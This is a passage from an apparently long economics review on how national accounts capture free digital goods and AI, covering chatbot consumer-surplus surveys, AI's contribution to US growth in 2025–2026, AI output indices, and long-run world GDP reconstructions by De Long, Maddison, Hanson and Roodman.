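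They also studied smartphone cameras. In a Dutch laboratory, 213 students said how much they would need to be paid to have their phone's cameras taped over for a month, and the median was about €68. The camera parts in a leading phone cost its maker only $20 to $35. The draft's calculation for the Netherlands adds 0.21 percentage points a year to growth. Its abstract gives 0.63 for smartphones, three times as much, without a calculation to support the difference. The 0.21 is uncertain too, since students aren't typical consumers and the median could plausibly be from €34 to €137.

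### The value of AI chatbots

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked a similar question about ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other AI tools. They surveyed about 1,500 American users in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026. Each user considered one offer, between $1 and $500, to give up all such tools for a month.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average sum required per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
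| Median sum required per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users in the United States | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year, from the average | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The study's text also gives the 2025 median as $2.27. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks later surveys, puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, but the average value per user had fallen slightly.

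American GDP is around $31 trillion a year, so the $67 billion increase between July 2025 and July 2026 is worth about 0.2 points of growth. That is a lot for one kind of product, but the figure depends on using the average. The Facebook calculation used the median "to avoid the results being unduly influenced by extreme observations". With the median, the surplus from AI rose from $4 billion in July 2025 to about $16 billion in March 2026, an increase worth only about 0.04 points.

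The average is so much higher because a minority of users put a very high value on these tools. About 12% of respondents turned down even $500, and counted at $500 each, they account for roughly half of the $124.50 average. That average could be too low, because these respondents may value the tools at more than $500, or too high, because nobody in the survey actually had to give anything up.

Caoui (2025) used people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers to estimate that surplus per user rose by 38 to 54% between 2024 and 2025, or by about $37 to $53 a month. This increase is plausible given the survey's average of $98, but much harder to reconcile with a median of $3.39.

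Another approach, one of several remedies that Coyle and Poquiz list, is to value free use at the price of the paid version. At $20 a month, the total for 115 million users would be about $28 billion a year. This probably overstates the value of the free versions, since most users have chosen not to pay for the better one.

### The productivity slowdown

Growth in output per hour in American business fell by more than half after 2004, just as smartphones, social networks and free online services were spreading. Some economists suspected that productivity was still growing quickly and the statistics were missing it. Measurement error could explain the slowdown only if the error grew after 2004, because a constant error would lower measured growth equally before and after.

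Byrne and colleagues tested this by applying the same corrections to figures from before and after 2004. They began with prices for computers and communications equipment, then added more speculative corrections for software and specialised equipment. Finally, they counted intangible investments that the accounts leave out, such as staff training and reorganisation.

| Growth in output per hour | 1995–2004 | 2004–2014 | Slowdown |
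|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 3.26% | 1.44% | 1.82 points |
| Computers and communications corrected | 3.53% | 1.57% | 1.96 points |
| Software and specialised equipment corrected too | 3.64% | 1.63% | 2.01 points |
| Intangible investment added too | 3.75% | 1.62% | 2.13 points |

Together, the corrections raise growth in both periods, but more before 2004, which makes the slowdown larger. Smaller corrections for online shopping, internet quality, shale oil and globalisation lower growth by about 0.1 points in the first period and raise it by about 0.1 points in the second. Even with those included, the slowdown is slightly larger than in the published figures.

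The main reason is that the United States came to import most of its computers. Domestic production of computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% by 2014. If statisticians miss an improvement in an imported computer, they understate investment and imports by the same amount, so the error doesn't affect GDP.

Byrne and colleagues also argue that most of the benefit from free online services doesn't belong in a measure of market productivity. People produce this benefit themselves by combining a purchase with their own time, like a parent who buys a football and spends an afternoon playing with the children. Byrne and colleagues therefore reject adding an estimate based on time spent online, which would raise growth in business output by about 0.3 percentage points a year. This is a good argument about productivity statistics, but it doesn't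 justify leaving those benefits out when judging how well off people are.

Syverson estimated that American output in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person, if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace. By the largest estimate he could construct, which values all leisure time at the average after-tax wage, consumer surplus from the internet had grown by $842 billion since 2004. That is less than a third of the missing output, and most other estimates were about a tenth as large or smaller.

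He also compared 30 countries. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of them, and the slowdown was no worse where more households had broadband or where digital industries were larger. In the United States, the digital industries' real output grew by 64% between 2004 and 2015, but it would have had to grow nearly fivefold to account for the whole gap.

If companies were paying workers to make products they gave away, total incomes might exceed total spending on output. Incomes did exceed spending after 2004, by about 0.4% of GDP a year. But the difference first appeared in 1998, while productivity was booming, and it came from unusually high profits rather than wages.

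These tests are strong evidence that growing measurement errors didn't cause the slowdown, but they don't rule out a constant error. If measured growth is half a percentage point too low every year, after fifty years true output will be about 28% higher than the statistics show.

### How large the annual bias is

The estimates cover different periods, and some of them overlap, so the figures below can't simply be added up.

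| Missed improvement | Effect on annual growth |
|---|---|
| Light | about 0.03 points, perhaps 0.2 in 1800 |
| Mobile phones, 1988–1996 | under 0.05 points |
| New and better consumer goods, 1990s | about 0.3 points or more |
| Creative destruction, 1983–2013 | about 0.5 points |
| Technology and intangible investment | about 0.5 points in 1995–2004, 0.2 in 2004–2014 |
| Facebook, 2003–2017 | 0.05 to 0.11 points |
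| AI chatbots, 2025–2026 | 0.04 to 0.2 points |

This evidence suggests a total bias of about 0.2 to 1 percentage point a year, with half a point a reasonable central guess. The low end counts only the technology and intangible investment missed after 2004. The high end adds up most of the larger estimates, with some double-counting. The GDP-B figures in the table also measure well-being more than production, so the lower half of the range is a better guide to productive capacity alone.

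Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, explain why AI might break this pattern. Semiconductors and the internet needed people to work alongside them, so the supply of human labour limited their effect on the economy. AI can do some of that work itself, which could allow much larger errors. Past technologies with large price errors also had small shares of spending. In an industry with 3% of spending, a 10-point error distorts total growth by 0.3 points, but at 30% of spending it would distort growth by 3 points.

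The argument is weaker where businesses use AI as an input. If a law firm replaces its researchers with AI, an error in the price of AI doesn't affect GDP as long as statisticians measure the firm's legal services correctly. Similarly, statisticians have badly mismeasured the prices of microprocessors with little effect on GDP.

Government and nonprofit services are harder to measure because they often have no market price. As Syverson notes, statisticians estimate the output of these services largely from what the workers and other inputs earn, which amounts to assuming almost no productivity growth. If AI allowed a public clinic to treat twice as many patients at the same cost, this method would record no growth. If true output grew by 30% a year in a tenth of the economy while the statistics showed no change in that tenth, measured GDP growth would be 3 percentage points too low.

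## What national accounts recorded of AI from 2024 to 2026

Economists using the same official figures disagree about whether AI investment drove American growth in 2025 or added nothing to it. AI spending accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year, according to a widely repeated estimate. Joseph Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs said it made "basically zero" difference over the whole year. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026), a news report, attributes most of the difference between these estimates to imported computer equipment.

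### Imported chips and the 92% figure

Computer equipment makes up about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and much of it comes from factories in Asia. Because US GDP subtracts imports, buying a foreign chip leaves it unchanged. Only the rest of the spending, such as on construction and American-made parts, adds to it.

Suppose a country's GDP rises by $100 billion in a year when its AI investment rises by $92 billion. The share of growth an economist attributes to AI then depends on how much of the new equipment was imported and whether the economist subtracts those imports.

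| $ billion | Three-quarters imported | All imported |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in AI investment | 92 | 92 |
| Rise in AI imports | 69 | 92 |
| AI investment minus AI imports | 23 | 0 |
| Everything else | 77 | 100 |
| Rise in GDP | 100 | 100 |
| AI's share of growth, ignoring imports | 92% | 92% |
| AI's share of growth, subtracting imports | 23% | 0% |

GDP is the same whichever method is used, so the dispute is only about how to divide growth among its causes. Subtracting imports is the better method here. If the companies had bought no chips, imports would have been lower too, so the country would not have lost 92% of its growth.

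Dividing by growth also makes AI's share unstable when growth is low. The chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows American growth at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 and 4% in the second. A contribution of half a percentage point would be 500% of growth in the first quarter and about 13% in the second. Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, told The Spokesman-Review that a rush to import goods before new tariffs had distorted growth in early 2025, which probably made AI look more important than it was.

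Rubinton attributed 39% of growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related business spending. She considers this probably the maximum, because some of the software, computers and research she counted may not have been for AI. The analyst Joseph Politano subtracted imports and estimated that AI investment contributed about 0.2 percentage points of the year's 2.2% growth. The research firm Capital Economics puts the contribution at about 0.3 points and expects roughly the same in 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026). Two or three tenths of a point seems the most reasonable estimate of AI investment's direct contribution.

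AI's full effect on GDP could be larger or smaller than investment minus imports, because that calculation leaves out its effects on consumer spending and on other projects. CBS News reports that rising AI shares have made wealthier Americans richer and encouraged them to spend more, which adds to GDP as consumption. But data centres compete with other projects for workers and materials. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* notes that business construction other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025.

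### Growth and productivity in 2026

American growth picked up in 2026. Real GDP rose at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, or about 1.1% over the three months, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The agency's *GDP Price Index* (2026) lists annual rates of 2.5% for the first quarter and 2.2% for the second.

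The agency's first estimate for the third quarter, a month earlier, was 3.4%. According to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had revised its software prices. The revision raised growth in current dollars by 0.6 percentage points and real growth by 0.9, so about a third of the increase in real growth came from lower measured inflation. Spread over a full year, a 0.9-point change to one quarter's annual rate amounts to about 0.2 points, as much as Politano estimates AI investment added in all of 2025.

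AI investment boomed in that quarter. Real investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and software investment at 9.6%, according to the first estimates in Rainey (2026), *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. But the economist Menzie Chinn, using the revised data, calculated in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added. His comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic.

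Some accounts made the opposite mistake to the one behind the 92% figure. *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports a calculation that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter growth, and says that AI investment is holding the American economy back. That conclusion includes the subtraction for imports but leaves out the investment that the subtraction cancels.

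Some estimates of AI's contribution to growth also remained high. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) covered a report in August that attributed around a third of growth to AI-related developments. CBS News cites Federal Reserve researchers as finding that AI spending was roughly 20% of GDP over the preceding year. The figure is presumably 20% of GDP growth, since a fifth of GDP would be more than $6 trillion, and CBS News puts the largest technology companies' 2026 spending at around $800 billion.

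Investment figures measure what companies spend on building AI. Any benefit from using it should appear in productivity, which is output per hour of work.

| Period | Annual growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

These figures cover businesses outside farming. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) gives the last figure, the Polish newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives those for 2024 and 2025, and The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the longer averages. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, as output rose 3.7% and hours worked barely changed. BLS published that estimate before GDP was revised upward,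 so the estimate may rise.

Productivity has grown faster than in the 2010s, but AI doesn't explain the timing especially well. The faster period began about three years before ChatGPT appeared, and productivity growth has slowed since 2024 even as the use of AI has spread. AI may have kept growth from slowing further, but the national totals can't confirm this.

Industry-level estimates haven't settled the question either. The BEA paper *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* estimates AI's effects indirectly, because the American accounts contain no line for AI. Its main model suggests that AI raises productivity and lets industries use fewer inputs. The results are less robust under a different assumption about when AI became pervasive.

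Coyle and Poquiz also point out that some of AI's benefits could lower measured output. If a chatbot correctly tells a parent that a child doesn't need to see a doctor, the family is at least as well off as after a paid visit, but there is no visit to count in GDP. Economists call this output-saving technical change. Coyle and Poquiz think total output may eventually rise anyway, as people spend the money and time they save on other things.

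### Measuring the output of AI itself

Korinek and McKelvey estimated how much AI the United States produces. Few companies publish the necessary data, so the estimate starts from electricity use. Each type of chip uses a known amount of power, so the power going to AI data centres and the mix of chips in them give the number of hours the chips worked. Multiplying those hours by the rental price of each type of chip gives the value of the computing. Their separate estimate from worldwide chip sales agreed reasonably well after allowing for the difference in coverage.

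Next they needed separate price indices for the two main uses of AI computing. For inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests, they took prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They sorted models into tiers by their scores on standard tests and tracked the cheapest model in each tier from month to month.

The price of a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell about 35-fold a year, or 97%. But answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer fell only about 16-fold, or 94%. Statistical agencies would regard a fall of 20 to 30% a year as exceptional even for semiconductors.

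The other use is training and research, which produces new models. Korinek and McKelvey used an existing estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. No good data exist on how companies divide their computing between the two uses, so Korinek and McKelvey assumed an even split.

| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
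| Growth in spending | | 145% | 142% |
| Growth in physical computing | | 212% | 214% |
| Growth in quality-adjusted inference | | 3,798% | 3,754% |
| Growth in quality-adjusted training | | 782% | 788% |
| Growth in quality-adjusted AI production | | 2,290% | 2,271% |

In 2024, spending on inference grew 145%, while the quantity of inference grew 3,798%. The difference comes almost entirely from the price index. Spending became 2.45 times as large and the price fell 16-fold, so the quantity became about 39 times as large.

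The last row also depends on the averaging method. Each figure is the simple average of the inference and training rates above it, whereas a Fisher index with the same even split gives about 1,750% in both years. That is still very fast growth, but the choice of formula alone changes the result by more than 500 percentage points.

The index probably overstates how fast prices fell for typical customers, because it tracks the cheapest model at each level of performance and many customers pay more for a model they know or for the best one available. Korinek and McKelvey also assume that each chip's rental price stays constant. That may have been harmless up to 2025, but it would be a poor assumption for 2026. In the third quarter, prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% after falling for decades, according to The National Memo.

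### An AI economy as large as the United States

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate what they call AI GDP. They imagine all the data centres and AI laboratories on an island that buys electricity and human labour from the mainland and sells AI services in return. AI GDP is the island's final output minus what it imports. In 2025 that was

$164 billion of AI services + $110 billion of training − $23 billion of electricity and labour = $251 billion

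which is similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines. AI services are worth more than the computing behind them because Korinek and McKelvey add a 50% markup, based on limited data about AI companies' margins. Training counts as investment because it produces models that companies go on using.

Real AI GDP in 2025 is estimated at $31.2 trillion in 2023 dollars, about the size of the entire US economy. This figure values 2025 output at 2023 prices by multiplying 2023 AI GDP, $41.9 billion, by the 744-fold rise in its quantity index over two years. Buyers did not actually spend that amount, and they would not have bought that much AI at 2023 prices.

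With 2025 as the base year, the quantity index still rises 744-fold, but AI GDP in 2025 dollars goes from about $0.3 billion to $251 billion. The comparison with the US economy no longer holds, because it depended on valuing AI at old prices and everything else at roughly current ones.

### Why so little reaches headline GDP

The simplest reason is that AI is still a small part of the economy. Even $251 billion is only about 0.8% of American GDP, and in 2023 the share was about 0.15%.

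Falling prices keep that share down. Spending on AI has grown by about 145% a year, far more slowly than the quantity of AI. Korinek and McKelvey compare the AI sector to a country whose exports multiply while their price collapses, so that it earns little more from them than before. Official price indices miss much of the improvement in quality, so real GDP doesn't fully record the larger quantity either.

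Much of this AI is also an intermediate good, like the baker's flour. If a drug company uses an AI model to screen molecules, a model ten times as good adds to GDP only if the company produces more or better drugs, or if it makes the same drugs with fewer workers and those it no longer needs produce something else. Coyle and Poquiz add that AI often comes inside products such as search engines and office software, where statisticians can't separate it from the rest of the product.

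Korinek and McKelvey calculate an upper bound by assuming that every improvement in AI translated directly into final output. Real GDP growth would then have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. US growth in 2025 would have been about 6%, which is high for a rich country but well below 30%.

A Fisher index applied to their figures gives nearly the same upper bound, but the result depends heavily on which year's prices are used as weights and how often they are updated. AI services were worth about 0.1% of GDP in 2023. With that weight, AI output growth of 3,798% adds 3.8 points to GDP growth in 2024, while with 2024 prices it adds only about 0.2. The Fisher average of the two is 2 points. If AI output grew steadily through each year, chaining the index every quarter would reduce the upper bounds to about 0.6 points in 2024 and 1.4 in 2025.

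They don't believe anything close to the bound is missing from GDP today. They accept the earlier finding that mismeasurement was too small to explain the productivity slowdown, and say that errors in measuring AI are not yet large enough to change headline figures materially. They are concerned about what happens if AI becomes a close substitute for workers in most jobs. Customers would then compare its price with a wage, and its price might stop falling so quickly. Growth in AI output that GDP had barely recorded could appear there quite suddenly.

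### Whether better AI is worth more

The largest uncertainty in these figures is how much the extra output is worth, since a 39-fold increase in quality-adjusted answers need not give users 39 times the benefit. Korinek and McKelvey measure quality by scores on standard tests, and they acknowledge that the link between those scores and economic value is uncertain. People often use a powerful model for a simple task, such as rewording an email, that a much weaker one could do. The blog Conversable Economist similarly objects that speed and power may be very valuable up to some point and worth little beyond it.

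Diane Coyle argues in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that people's needs determine economic value, whatever a technology can do. Once a technology has solved a problem cheaply, growth comes from problems still unsolved. Printing now makes up 0.5% of British GDP and electricity generation about 2%, although the economy couldn't function without either. A scribe in 1450 might have expected printing to become the main source of growth, and an observer in the 1880s might have expected the same of electricity. Coyle expects AI's share of GDP to fall as the shares of printing and electricity did, and value to move towards human relationships and handmade things.

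The history of electricity and the printing press is a good reason not to judge AI's importance by its share of GDP, but it is a weaker guide to future growth. Electricity's small share of GDP today doesn't show how much it added to output while factories and homes were adopting it. Forecasts of explosive growth also depend on AI being able to take over most of the tasks that people move on to after automation, which neither electricity nor the printing press could do.

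AI's share of spending is rising for now. Spending on AI has more than doubled each year even as its price has collapsed. Spending on cotton cloth also rose as its price fell in the early nineteenth century, long before cloth's share of spending shrank. The comparison is loose because AI models have gained entirely new uses as well as becoming cheaper.

### Plans for AI accounts

Statistical agencies have begun preparing to measure AI separately. Coyle and Poquiz note that the 2025 edition of the international rulebook for national accounts lists AI as a distinct type of software. Under the same edition, countries should also record data as an asset, normally valued at what it cost to produce. That will make AI easier to find in the accounts, but valuing assets at cost can miss improvements in quality. If a company learns to train a much better model on the same budget, its recorded investment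 stays the same unless statisticians also adjust the price index.

The most developed American proposal is for a satellite account, which rearranges official figures to show an activity that cuts across the usual industries. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) explains that BEA already has such accounts for tourism, outdoor recreation and the digital economy. An earlier working paper by the same three BEA economists (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) set out a framework for an AI account that would bring together AI production from across the economy. The account would leave headline GDP unchanged. It would show how much of GDP consists of producing AI, but not how much AI adds to the rest of the economy.

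In a blog post, BEA's director, Arora (2026), lists AI's effects on workers, productivity and the economy among the measurement problems facing statistical agencies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks BEA, BLS and the Census Bureau to study AI's effect on the labour market, according to Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The plan and two bills in Congress would coordinate the work through a new AI Workforce Research Hub.

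AI companies hold most of the data needed to measure how much people use AI. Existing surveys usually ask only whether a business uses AI, so a firm that tries a chatbot once a month looks the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI. *Counting AI*, published by the Brookings Institution, proposes combining official surveys with usage records from AI providers in an index of how intensively each industry and region uses generative AI. In the longer run, it proposes that the national accounts identify AI-related capital and services separately.

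Korinek and McKelvey suggest putting their estimates of computing capacity and spending in a satellite account, and they want agencies to start while the sector is still small. Their method would count the free use that revenue figures miss, because it starts from the amount of computing that companies do. Waiting could be a problem, since national accountants took decades after the first proposals to start counting research and development as investment.

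## Estimates of GDP before modern statistics

One argument for explosive growth in AI forecasts is that growth has already risen from almost nothing among hunter-gatherers to about 3% a year today, so it could rise again. Researchers have had to reconstruct nearly every early figure behind that argument, because even as late as the year 1000 nobody kept the records needed to calculate GDP.

### People times income

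The usual method multiplies population by average income. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) estimates world output in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, based on 4 million people with an average income of $400 a year. The $400 is the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, an assumption that no record from the time confirms.

Population estimates rest on somewhat more evidence than GDP estimates. Rome and China took censuses, and scholars can estimate how many people a given kind of farming could feed. Published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because authors copied and adjusted each other's numbers. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas supplies many of the early figures, acknowledged that they had sometimes "just pulled numbers out of the sky," though "not often."

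Estimates for particular places show how uncertain the totals must be. The historian Sean Manning, quoted in *Flipping the Narrative in 'Slouching Towards Utopia'* (2025), notes that scholars still disagree by a factor of five about the population of the Americas in 1492, and that they took decades to agree on the population of the Roman Empire to within a factor of two.

What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found only two serious attempts at a long-run series of world income, Maddison's and the economist Brad De Long's. Maddison's work still underlies Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, which covers AD 1 to 2025. Many of his early figures are assumptions about growth rates. For 1500 to 1820, he preferred to assume that income per person did not grow in Asia and Africa, and that it grew 0.1% a year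 in Latin America and Eastern Europe and 0.2% a year in Western Europe.

De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, instead estimated all incomes before 1820 from population figures. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth was associated with about $1,165 more income per person. He assumed that the same relationship held earlier, so population growth of 0.1% a year implied about $117 more per person than no growth. These income estimates therefore provide no separate evidence about living standards.

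| | Population | Income per person, De Long | Income per person, Maddison | Error range for population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | $344 | $400 (assumed subsistence) | ±100% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | $404 | $467 | ±75% |
| 1000 | 265 million | $494 | $453 | about ±46% |
| 1500 | 425 million | $512 | $566 | about ±31% |

The error ranges come from a database built for climate modelling. Its compilers don't state how likely the true figure is to fall inside a given range. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) uses the ranges to give ancient data less weight.

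De Long estimates that income per person rose by 22% in the first millennium, while Maddison estimates that it fell by 3%. Later research has changed the estimated timing of some growth. Felice's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy* puts European income per person in 1500 above $1,000, compared with Maddison's $771, which implies faster growth in the late Middle Ages and slower growth afterwards.

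### De Long's allowance for new goods

Both series value past output at 1990 prices and ignore the smaller range of goods on sale at the time. Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* reports that, by Maddison's figures, a Roman in Italy had an income between those of an average Malawian and an average Madagascan today. But a Malawian can buy antibiotics or a mobile phone, which did not exist in Roman times.

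De Long tried to correct for the growing variety of goods. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of kinds of goods available. He judged that about three-quarters of world spending now goes on kinds of goods that didn't exist in 1800, so he assumed that there are four times as many kinds today and multiplied growth since 1800 by four. He admitted choosing this factor "somewhat arbitrarily", and published a version of his preferred estimates without it.

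| World output, 1800–2000 | Multiplied by | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Without the allowance | 59 | 2.1% |
| With the allowance | 234 | 2.8% |

An extra 0.7 points a year is close to the half point that later work on quality and new goods suggests, but the reasoning behind it is weaker. It implies that four times the income would fully compensate someone who could buy only the kinds of goods sold in 1800, whereas Trammell's horse society suggests that no income might be enough. The allowance also starts abruptly in 1800, which sharpens the break between the old economy and the modern one. Roodman leaves it out because goods also improved between 800 and 1800, by an amount he can't estimate.

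### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson used De Long's adjusted series, with different population figures before 10,000 BC, to describe history as a few long periods of steady growth. His model adds together several economies that each grow at a constant rate. A fast-growing economy can start out too small to affect the total, but once it outgrows the older one, total growth rises to its rate. In the version he prefers, the old and new economies can also help or displace each other, which makes the change more gradual or more sudden.

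| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred version | Start of dominance, preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In the preferred version, farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry doubles it about 140 times as fast as farming. Hanson adds a third ratio of about 150, between hunting and the earlier growth of animal brains. If another mode arrived with a similar speed-up, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. This narrow range comes from only three ratios, one of which relies on brain growth rather than economic output. The timing is even less certain, with one way of counting putting the next mode in 2067 or 2075 and another in 1976 or 1996.

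Hanson tested the simple version by fitting it to data up to 1900. It projected a 35-fold increase in output over the following century, close to the 37-fold increase in the series that includes De Long's allowance for new goods. Without that allowance, the increase is under 19-fold.

The preferred version has done worse since. In the model, industry overtakes farming in 2020, when total growth should be about 5.7% a year, midway between their two rates. World growth is still only about 3%, or a little under 4% with De Long's allowance.

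### Roodman's accelerating economy

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, replaced the separate modes with one continuous process. Leaving out random shocks and a small term for depreciation, his model is

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B*

where *Y* is GWP and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is constant. If *B* is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. Roodman's preferred estimate, from data since 10,000 BC, is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%.

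Each doubling then takes about 68% as long as the one before. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so the next doublings would take about 13 years, 9 years, 6 years and so on. This infinite series adds up to 41 years, which implies infinite output around 2060. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. This date is earlier because the model predicts faster growth than the world has had recently.

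The economic reasoning is that everyone can use the same idea at once. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology as well raises it to four. Four times the output allows four times as much investment, so each input next grows by four units instead of one, from two to six, and output rises from four to 36. Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology and population grow at fixed rates regardless of output.

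Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output, which is impossible, as a sign that the model stops working as the economy approaches that point, because real innovations take time to spread and the planet receives a limited flow of energy. When he adds natural resources that growth uses up, output collapses instead of exploding. He concludes that long-run growth is unstable and could go sharply in either direction.

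A well-known projection from 1960 gives reason for caution. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and projected that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

Roodman's model also fits parts of the record badly. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its projections. He repeated this for later dates and found output unusually high again in 1870 and 1913, and unusually low since 1990. If the model were right, these misses would be scattered at random.

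He checked whether errors in the ancient data could change the result. Scaling the early figures down moved the median date to 2050, and scaling them up moved it to 2043. These checks offer limited reassurance because each one moved all the early figures in the same direction. The shape of the curve is more sensitive to an error at one date, such as an estimate for AD 1 that is too low when the one for 1500 is right.

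### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) argues that the early data can't support a curve like Roodman's. De Long and a classic paper by the economist Michael Kremer use the same population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC, which Garfinkel traced to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth clearly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thinks a one-off change explains that at least as well as a trend going back to the first farmers.

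The table uses De Long's figures, without the allowance for new goods, and changes only the estimate of world output in AD 1 to show how much depends on it.

| True output in AD 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC–AD 1 | Growth per year, AD 1–1500 | Growth in 1900–2000 (3.0%) compared with AD 1–1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the estimate | 0.03% | 0.12% | 24 times |
| As estimated | 0.04% | 0.08% | 39 times |
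| Twice the estimate | 0.05% | 0.03% | 97 times |

If the estimate is right, the growth rate doubled after AD 1, as steady acceleration would suggest, but if true output was twice the estimate, the growth rate fell. Errors in income alone could be that large. Manning notes that, where good records exist, an ordinary worker might consume twice as much in the best times as in the worst.

The last column still holds despite these problems. Twentieth-century growth could be less than ten times the rate between AD 1 and 1500 only if the earlier rate was above 0.3% a year. At that rate, output would have grown about 90-fold by 1500. De Long's figure for 1500 would then imply that the 170 million people alive in AD 1 had about $14 a year each, far too little to live on.

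The speed-up after the start of farming holds up in the same way, at least as a difference between long averages. Suppose output in the million years before 10,000 BC had grown at even a tenth of the rate of the following ten thousand years. If income per person was constant and the population reached 4 million by 10,000 BC, the world would have started with less than one person. These averages can't show whether growth within each period was steady, accelerating or a mixture of booms and collapses.

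Paul Christiano, whose definition of slow takeoff uses doubling times, accepted much of Garfinkel's case in an exchange beneath the post. He agreed that a 1.5-fold error in the estimate for AD 1 could remove the apparent acceleration. But he still preferred a continuous trend, partly because a model with several separate growth modes needs more parameters to fit the same history. The better data after 1500 also show growth rising over several centuries. In De Long's unadjusted series, it was 0.3% a year in 1500–1700, then 0.6%, 1.2% and 3.0% in the next three centuries.

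Garfinkel replied that a single transition lasting a few hundred years would look much the same. The recent data therefore fit both accounts. Part of the early increase may also have come from the spread of American crops such as maize and potatoes to the rest of the world, which can't happen again.

Archaeology may eventually help, since researchers can use the number of dated remains in a region to roughly estimate its population. *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (2026) estimates that population growth in northern South America rose about 13-fold around 3,600 years ago, from 0.008% to 0.1% a year. But its statistical model assumes two constant growth rates with a break between them, so it would show a jump even if growth had accelerated gradually. Christiano made the same criticism of earlier studies of this kind.

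Whether growth accelerates smoothly or in jumps mainly affects forecasts of timing. Roodman, in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, finds it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and points out that Hanson's episodes also lead to extreme growth. A smooth curve implies that the next acceleration is already due, whereas another jump would need a new cause, and two past jumps are too few to predict when it would come. The historical record is good evidence that growth rates can rise more than tenfold, but it is not a reliable guide to whether they will do so by 2047.

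### More people and richer people

Early growth in GWP was mostly growth in population. The table again uses De Long's series without the allowance for new goods.

| Growth per year | Population | Income per person | Total output | Population's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 0.04% | 0.002% | 0.04% | 96% |
| AD 1–1500 | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.08% | 79% |
| 1500–1800 | 0.25% | 0.11% | 0.37% | 69% |
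| 1800–1900 | 0.59% | 0.56% | 1.16% | 51% |
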